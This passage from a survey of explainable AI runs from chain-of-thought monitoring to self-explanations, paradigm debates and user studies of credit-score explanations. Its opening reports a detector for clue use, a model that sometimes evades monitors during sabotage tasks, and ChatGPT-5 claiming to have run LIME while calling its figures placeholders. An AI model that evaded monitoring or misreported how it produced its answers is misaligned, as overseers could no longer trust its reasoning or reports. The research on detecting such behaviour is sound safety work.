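For that developer, METR built an automated detector that was given the reasoning but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. But false alarms can outnumber correct ones when misbehaviour is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all of them and also flag about 38 others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

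Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can complete far more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. METR's argument does not cover those tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. By contrast, Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's more powerful models have been scoring better on Anthropic's internal tests for unfaithful reasoning.

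### Self-explanations against attribution methods

A language model can also produce the kinds of explanation that SHAP or a counterfactual search would calculate. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared the model's own explanations with calculated ones when the model had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are different cameras. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets, three of them newly made so that the models could not have seen them in training.

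Each model gave its answer, a score for every feature, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. The researchers compared these explanations with those from three methods built for this task: LEMON, which is based on LIME; MINUN, which searches for counterfactuals; and CERTA, which scores features and searches for counterfactuals.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring features first and plotted how the model's performance fell. A small area under this curve means performance fell quickly, so the scores identified features that mattered. To test the counterfactuals, they ran the model on the edited records. The table gives results for whole fields, such as a product's title.

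| | Self-explanations | Calculated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Edits that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The self-explanations also changed with the prompt. The researchers tried a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with worked examples. For Claude and Llama, the correlation between feature rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6.

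When the researchers asked how the models had produced their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula. In several replies it also called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full algorithm. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

The tests favour the calculated explanations to some extent. CERTA finds a counterfactual by altering a record until the answer changes, so its 100% score is close to guaranteed. A self-explanation is not checked in this way, but a user could check it by submitting the edited record to the model. The gap in feature scores is harder to dismiss, although that test removes features, which resembles how the methods behind the calculated explanations produce their scores.

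Calculated explanations take far more computation, because each one requires many runs of the language model, whereas a self-explanation comes with the answer. Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two in a system called Ellmer. It collects the top features from the three self-explanations, keeps those that recur most often, and tests only changes to those features. If their scores add up to too little, it widens the list. Ellmer was nearly as faithful as the full methods and used roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much text. It seems sensible to use self-explanations this way, as quick guesses that a more reliable method then checks.

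### How the three objections carry over

A language model's explanations of its own answers can also be unreliable, but for a different reason. Rudin criticized the use of a second, simpler model to imitate the original. A language model explains itself without a second model, but its explanation can describe a different process from the one that produced the answer.

The objection about trust applies more strongly to written explanations than to heat maps, because fluent text is more persuasive, as the experiment on skin diagnosis found. Teofili and colleagues also found that, with two of the three prompts, Claude's feature scores were much less faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The explanations were therefore worst when users most needed a warning. Worked examples in the prompt removed most of the difference, and the other two models hardly showed it.

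The claim that explanations are of little use carries over least well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another AI model, then predicts its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

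gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. This test also avoids a weakness of planted hints, which is that newer models follow them less often, so researchers have fewer cases to count.

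Part of the gain comes from the model's access to its own workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model that could only guess at the other's reasons therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that AI observers can bypass explanations, so their predictions may reflect their own knowledge. Measuring the gain over a prediction made without the explanation reduces this problem.

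Explanations can still fail seriously despite an average gain. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five observers then made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

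## Do the objections assume one notion of explanation?

Critics have held explanation methods to several standards. They have asked whether a heat map changes when the network's weights change, whether a feature that a method scores highly is related to the outcome, whether two methods agree, and whether doctors make better diagnoses when given explanations. A method may fail such a test because it is faulty, or because its developers never meant it to do what the test measures.

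In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025), Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues cite seven works that question the reliability, trustworthiness or usefulness of XAI. They say these criticisms assume a single view of what explanations are and how people can know them, and argue that XAI methods rest on several incompatible views.

### Four views of explanation

Ontology is the study of what exists, and epistemology is the study of knowledge. Applied to XAI, they raise two questions. Does a model's output have a true explanation, whatever anyone thinks about it? If so, how much of that explanation can people discover? Mattioli and colleagues read the papers that introduced well-known methods, looked at how the developers defined, built and tested their explanations, and sorted the methods into four groups:

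- **Logical positivists** hold that a true explanation exists and that people can find all of it by inspecting the model.
- **Contemporary realists** agree that it exists, but think people can study it only from a particular standpoint or for a particular task.
- **Interpretivists** hold that explanations exist only in people's minds, so a good one matches how people understand things.
- **Postmodernists** do not accept that a single output has an explanation of its own. They deal only in comparisons, for instance between one input and another.

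The table shows where four heat map methods fall.

| Group | Heat map method | Reason for placing it there | Also in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical positivist | plain gradient | it follows directly from the model | guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, influence functions |
| Contemporary realist | Grad-CAM | its developers tested how well it locates objects | LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations |
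| Interpretivist | layer-wise relevance propagation | its developers laid down what an explanation is, then judged the maps by eye | networks that compare parts of a photograph with known examples |
| Postmodern | integrated gradients | it explains an input only relative to a reference input | DeepLIFT, language models' self-explanations |

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the network's output. At each layer it divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a score. The pixel scores add up, at least approximately, to the output. The other three methods in the table also pass information back from the output, so Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a small technical change can bring a large change in assumptions.

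Mattioli and colleagues treat their four groups of explanation methods as paradigms, a term they take from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. For Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of assumptions, problems and standards that a scientific community shares, and rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. Mattioli and colleagues say that comparing methods from different groups may therefore be difficult or meaningless. Their example is DeepLIFT, which explains how an output differs from the output for a reference input. Scientists assume that a model's output for one patient has an explanation. As Mattioli and colleagues read it, DeepLIFT is incompatible with that assumption, so a scientist who uses or tests it runs into a contradiction.

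### Problems with the classification

We can use the refused loan to test whether these groups really differ. With an applicant who had nothing as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients, which belong to different groups, both give income a score of 1 and savings a score of 0.5. Relevance propagation, from a third group, gives the same scores if we treat income up to the cap as a single unit, because the last step of the formula adds 1 for income to 0.5 for savings and the method passes those amounts back.

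Relevance propagation, SHAP and integrated gradients agree because all three require the scores to add up to an output, or to the difference between two outputs. Mattioli and colleagues treat this requirement as a sign of an interpretivist view when they discuss relevance propagation, because its developers simply asserted what an explanation is, but SHAP and integrated gradients have much the same requirement. They also call integrated gradients postmodern partly because its developers argued from desirable conditions. Lundberg and Lee argued for SHAP in the same way, yet SHAP is in the realist group.

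Using a reference doesn't make an explanation less factual either. The difference in height between two buildings depends on both buildings, but not on anyone's opinion. Once someone has chosen a model, an input and a reference, integrated gradients has one correct result. Mattioli and colleagues partly allow for this. They class DeepLIFT as realist when it forms part of SHAP, because SHAP takes its references from the training data. By that reasoning, a bank could move integrated gradients out of the postmodern group by using the average applicant as the reference instead of an applicant who has nothing, which seems too small a change to count as a scientific revolution.

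The strangest split in Mattioli and colleagues' scheme concerns influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if developers had left out one training example. They classify influence functions as logical positivist, but they classify retraining the model without the example as realist. Yet retraining is the obvious way to check the estimate, and the comparison is meaningful.

Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between groups are not always clear, and that later researchers may justify a method differently from its inventors. Their classification is best read as a record of how developers first argued for their methods. It shows how often developers relied on pictures that looked right, but it is much less useful for understanding what a method's scores mean.

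The appeal to Kuhn is also doubtful. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn listed standards that scientists share even when they favour rival theories, such as accuracy and consistency. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, cite the same book by Kuhn but call XAI "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have yet to settle what the field is about, what its terms mean and how to test its results. If so, XAI has no established paradigms that could be incommensurable. Han and colleagues also showed that many attribution methods, including some from three of the four groups, fit a simple function to the model near one case, which gives a common basis for comparing them.

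### Objections that need a shared standard

Mattioli and colleagues could be wrong about their groups and still be right about the critics. Some objections work only if the methods they criticize share a standard.

The objection that methods disagree most clearly assumes one notion of explanation. In one of the seven works, a study of mammograms, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan found that three methods highlighted different areas. That counts against the methods only if all three were meant to explain the same thing. The gradient and the Shapley values differed for the refused loan, yet both were correct. Schuster and Boge allow for this by requiring agreement only between methods with the same goal.

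The philosopher Juan Durán openly applied a single standard, that of scientific explanation. According to Mattioli and colleagues, his *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), which uses medicine as its case study, concluded that no current approach meets that standard. They reply that a method's premises can still fit science, and that each scientific field must judge whether the method is useful there.

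Durán demands a scientific explanation, but philosophers don't agree on what that is. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that philosophers found the classic theory, on which explaining means deducing from laws, inadequate, and that decades of work have produced no generally accepted successor. Some explanations cite causes, while others are statistical or mathematical. Räz concludes that an account of a model isn't good just because it fits one of these theories, and by the same reasoning it isn't bad just because it fails to fit one. Durán's conclusion could still be a fair warning to a doctor who treats a heat map as an account of a disease, but it is a weak objection to an engineer who uses the same map to look for a stray hospital tag.

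Some critics object that suppressor variables get high scores although they are unrelated to the outcome. Whether this objection holds depends on what the scores are supposed to explain, which Freiesleben and König recommend always stating. The scores may be meant to explain the model's prediction, the real quantity that the model predicts, or some part of the model's internals. Critics who call a suppressor's high score a false positive assume that the scores should explain the real quantity.

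The critics can reasonably reply that many developers never chose a target. Haufe and colleagues ask researchers to define the problem formally, design a method for it, and then test the method on data where the right answer is known. They expect this to produce "notions" of correctness, in the plural, so their proposal allows different kinds of explanation, provided that each addresses a clearly defined problem.

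Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her argument also assumes one notion of explanation, in which explaining a model means imitating it with a simpler model.

### Objections that do not

Other objections test a method against the claims made for it. If a heat map shows what a network has learned, the map must depend on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested only this implication when they scrambled the weights, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation belongs to the logical positivist group, where explanations are supposed to come entirely from the model, so it failed by the strictest standard of its own group. Yona and Greenfeld's reply that the result depends on the images is a better defence than appealing to differences between paradigms.

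The chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, another of the seven works, measured how well eight methods located disease, which was a fairer test of some methods than of others. It was fair to Grad-CAM because, according to Mattioli and colleagues, Grad-CAM's developers justified it by its ability to locate objects. The plain gradient was not justified this way, so its low score on that measure is weaker evidence against it.

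Brunet, Anderson and Zemel can't have assumed that different methods share a notion of explanation, because their main comparison applied only one method, Shapley values, to different models. Their objection concerns what a lender may infer from the scores.

Experiments with users don't need a theory of explanation. Jabbour and colleagues counted correct diagnoses with and without heat maps, and their result would stand even if we called the maps "extra pictures". Such a trial can't show whether the maps were accurate, or whether they would help someone with another task, such as debugging.

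The remaining two works, one by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam and one by Miller, also concern how people use explanations to make decisions. Only Durán's work, of the seven, clearly judges all methods by one notion of explanation, though the mammogram and chest X-ray studies do so in part. Mattioli and colleagues identify a real mistake but attribute it to too many critics.

### Pluralism by question and purpose

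Explanatory pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate kinds of explanation, does not depend on Kuhn, and the state of the field makes some version of it attractive. In *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) describe four problems: researchers disagree about what XAI covers, lack precise and widely adopted definitions, motivate their work poorly, and evaluate it inconsistently. They attribute these problems to the difficulty of working across disciplines and to a lack of scientific rigour. The absence of a shared definition is a problem for critics who assume one. It is equally a problem for Mattioli and colleagues, because Moshkovitz and colleagues found that few papers formally define explainability, so a method that seems to rest on a distinct philosophy may only lack a definition.

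Freiesleben and König say that an explanation method may serve many purposes but must serve at least one, and that its developers should show how. In their view, researchers should discard a method if nobody can think of a situation in which its explanations would help someone. The purpose determines how the method should be tested. A method for debugging has to help developers find faults, and a method that estimates some property of the model has to do so accurately and efficiently. Researchers can then compare methods with the same purpose on the same benchmark.

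Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations by what they allow people to change. The starting point is a theory of causation on which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y, or change how likely Y is. An explanation shows people where to intervene, and they may want to intervene on one output, on the model's general behaviour, on a person's understanding, or on the way an organisation uses the model. That gives four kinds, which for the refused loan would answer questions like these:

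| Kind | Question about the loan | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the model led to this refusal? | Change an input and run the model again |
| Expectation | How does the model treat applicants in general? | Check whether more savings ever lower the score |
| Explication | Can this applicant understand the refusal? | Ask the applicant questions about it |
| Role | Should the bank use this model for loans at all? | Examine the law and whether staff can overrule the model |

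No kind of explanation replaces another, but some depend on others. Explication depends on accurate diagnosis, because an account that an applicant can understand still has to match what happened inside the model. The justifications that GPT-4V wrote for another model's skin diagnoses would fail on this view, however fluent and clear they were.

Yao classes heat maps, LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic tools, while Mattioli and colleagues spread such methods across all four of their groups. Yao would prefer people to call these tools "AI model diagnostics" and compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane before a crash. Investigators need that data, but their report also covers the crew, the maintenance and the regulations.

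The diagnostic category is too broad to settle every dispute, since it includes both the gradient and the Shapley values, which measure different things. Räz distinguishes more finely between what an explanation explains and what it uses to do so. A typical heat map uses a trained model to explain one output. An account of why networks in general do well on new data might use the training procedure to explain the behaviour of a whole class of models.

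A contrast narrows the question further. The open-ended "Why did the bank refuse me?" can become "Which similar applicants did it accept?", which calls for specific cases. Räz warns that narrowing can hide other questions. Asking how the applicant would have to change takes the model for granted and leaves out whether the bank should have used a different one.

### Does pluralism protect bad methods?

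If methods from different groups could not be judged by a common standard, a developer could dismiss any criticism as coming from another paradigm. For example, an edge detector uses no trained network, so its outline of a bird explains nothing about why a network answered "bird". Yet the outline meets the standard Mattioli and colleagues ascribe to interpretivists, because it matches what people expect to see. A critic must be able to object that the outline has nothing to do with the network, whatever view of explanation the developer holds.

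Mattioli and colleagues don't defend such a method, and their scheme adds a new ground for criticism, that a method is being used in the wrong field. They say that medical research, for example, should use only methods compatible with the realist view. This would permit SHAP and cast doubt on integrated gradients, even where the two give identical scores. They also suggest that user studies could evaluate methods from all four groups, and that scientists could test whether relevance propagation is useful in their own field. These are good suggestions, but they work only if the same test can apply to methods from different groups.

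Räz's version of pluralism sets two minimum requirements for an explanation. People must be able to grasp it, at least with training or guidance, and it must rest on facts. The edge detector fails the second requirement, and a complete record of a network's weights, training data and training history fails the first. The requirements conflict because making an account easier to grasp usually means leaving out or distorting some facts. Räz therefore asks that people label such distortions openly, and notes that the labels tend to disappear when others reuse the work.

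What counts as an adequate explanation may vary with the audience, but Räz argues that this variation has limits. If the person asking could decide freely whether an answer was adequate, anything would count as an explanation. Räz hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but admits that nobody has yet produced such a set.

Freiesleben and König come closer to exempting XAI methods from criticism, listing "XAI methods can be wrong" among the field's misconceptions. Researchers have shown that small changes to a model can make SHAP or LIME produce almost any explanation, and others have concluded that these methods are unreliable. Freiesleben and König reply that a simple explanation can't capture every aspect of a complex model, and that each method correctly describes the aspect it covers while other methods describe the rest.

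This is true of the gradient in the loan example, which correctly describes the effect of small changes and nothing else. It is less convincing as a general rule. Software that estimates Shapley values from a sample can miss the true values. A method can also fail to show what its developers say it shows. For example, they may present a heat map as a picture of what the network has learned when it barely depends on the network's weights. Freiesleben and König themselves conclude from the manipulated explanations that the output of these methods is very hard to interpret. They want developers to supply instructions on what a high, negative or near-zero score means, how the settings affect it, and when to use another method instead.

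### Can a model have reasons?

People usually explain their own decisions by giving reasons, such as beliefs and desires. A judge might say she passed a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and she wanted to give him a chance to reform. How much we should demand of XAI depends partly on whether it can offer anything similar.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that it can. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Studying its code would take far longer, and calculating the flow of electrons longer still.

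Zerilli's argument begins with fairness between people and machines. If a machine takes over a person's job, we should normally expect the same kind of explanation from it as we would from the person. Suppose a council says it banned tall buildings because it wants to preserve nearby parks and believes the ban will protect them. Residents can judge the decision from those reasons without examining the councillors' brains.

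He then argues that such explanations are good enough in their own right, because they are short and let people predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases. He asks that these predictions be at least as accurate as those people can make from a human official's stated reasons. An explanation that meets this standard may be highly idealised and need not match the system's inner states. It gives someone who knows the subject, such as an expert in fair sentencing, enough to judge whether the decision was good, but doesn't itself show that it was.

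For a neural network that assesses prisoners for parole, the inputs and the patterns learned in training correspond to beliefs, and the task of assigning a risk score corresponds to a desire. Suppose one learned pattern is that offenders over 21 are high risk if the seriousness of their offence is above 8 out of 10. An observer who knew this and a few similar rules could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 would get a low score.

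The weak point is the claim that predicting the output is enough. Zerilli imagines a tool that links a prisoner's Hispanic heritage to criminality, and says that this "belief" would be enough to mount a legal challenge. But the challenge would succeed only if the tool used heritage. As with COMPAS and race, a rule that mentions heritage could predict the scores fairly well even if the tool ignores heritage. Zerilli does say that the factors in an explanation must have been "in fact operative", but this requires a true statement about causes, not only accurate predictions.

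Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects Zerilli's view after considering two broad accounts of reasons. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose someone to act, and they involve an attitude that something counts in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how a black box's states could amount to such an attitude. On the second, giving someone's reasons means showing what made their decision seem good from their own point of view. Whoever gives the reasons must be able to answer questions about this accurately, and the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that others can recognise. Graff concludes that black boxes, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.

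The refused applicant might ask why income counts only up to a certain point. A loan officer could reply that beyond that point, extra income doesn't make people more likely to repay. That answer has to come from the bank, because neither the Shapley values nor the formula contains it.

Language models seem better candidates, since they readily answer questions about why a choice was right. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and the experiments with planted hints show that a model's reasoning often omits what changed its answer. Zerilli's defence concerned networks trained to make specific predictions, which he considered too simple to deceive anyone, rather than language models.

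Zerilli and Graff agree on more than their titles suggest, since Zerilli claims only that it is useful to treat a network as if it had beliefs, not that it literally has them. Graff's alternative, that XAI provides causal explanations, seems the better description for most uses. "A different recorded heritage would have changed your score" is strong grounds for complaint and attributes no beliefs to the software. Talking about the model's reasons adds little to that explanation and, as Graff warns, may lead people to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

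The dispute also bears on the criticism of post-hoc methods in *Justifiability and AI*. The paper bases this criticism on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act whether or not they are good, and normative reasons, which justify the action. It argues that an effective explanation should provide motivating reasons. If Graff is right that a black box has no motivating reasons, no method could provide them. The criticism would then apply to people who present feature scores as the model's reasons, but not to those who present them as information about causes. *Artificial intelligence explainability* similarly says that XAI methods can offer causal and logical explanations but not good reasons that would justify a decision to the people it affects.

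### Questions an explanation cannot answer

Philosophers can distinguish these kinds of explanation, but people who receive an explanation often don't. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studies what happens when someone wants to know something that an explanation doesn't contain.

In one study, researchers trained a small neural network on six features of credit applicants and presented its output as a score for raising a credit card limit. They then interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: feature scores from SHAP, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

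For each explanation, the interviewers asked which features had the biggest impact, whether a given feature helped or hurt, whether raising it would increase the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so and made assumptions instead. Four of the nine used the SHAP scores to infer what would happen if a feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine ranked the features by the steepness or shape of their curves.

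Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the answers to all four questions were then on the screen. People tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One participant, who had wrongly inferred the ranking of features from the curves, took SHAP scores that seemed to match as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation for each question didn't reliably help either, because it never pointed out the error in the earlier inference.

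The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells people why the explanation they have can't answer their question, then shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. Some used the full chatbot, some used a version that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and some had no chatbot. Then, without help, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. For six of the questions, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response when it was right.

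| Preparation | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% with the SHAP scores. "Cannot tell" was the wrong answer to those questions, so learning to give it more often would not explain this gain. These people also spent longer with the explanations than people who had no chatbot, which may account for part of the gain. The two chatbots took similar amounts of time, so extra time is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Even with the full version, people got more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer wrong.

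This makes other experiments with users harder to interpret. If people do no better with an explanation, it may contain nothing useful, or they may have mistaken it for the answer to another question. The practical result is the same for a hospital deciding whether to display heat maps, but the remedies differ. Xuan and colleagues recommend that studies of understanding include questions that the explanation can't answer, because a test limited to what it shows would not detect the second problem. A language model classified 77.5% of the participants' messages to the two chatbots as asking for something that the explanation on the screen did not contain.
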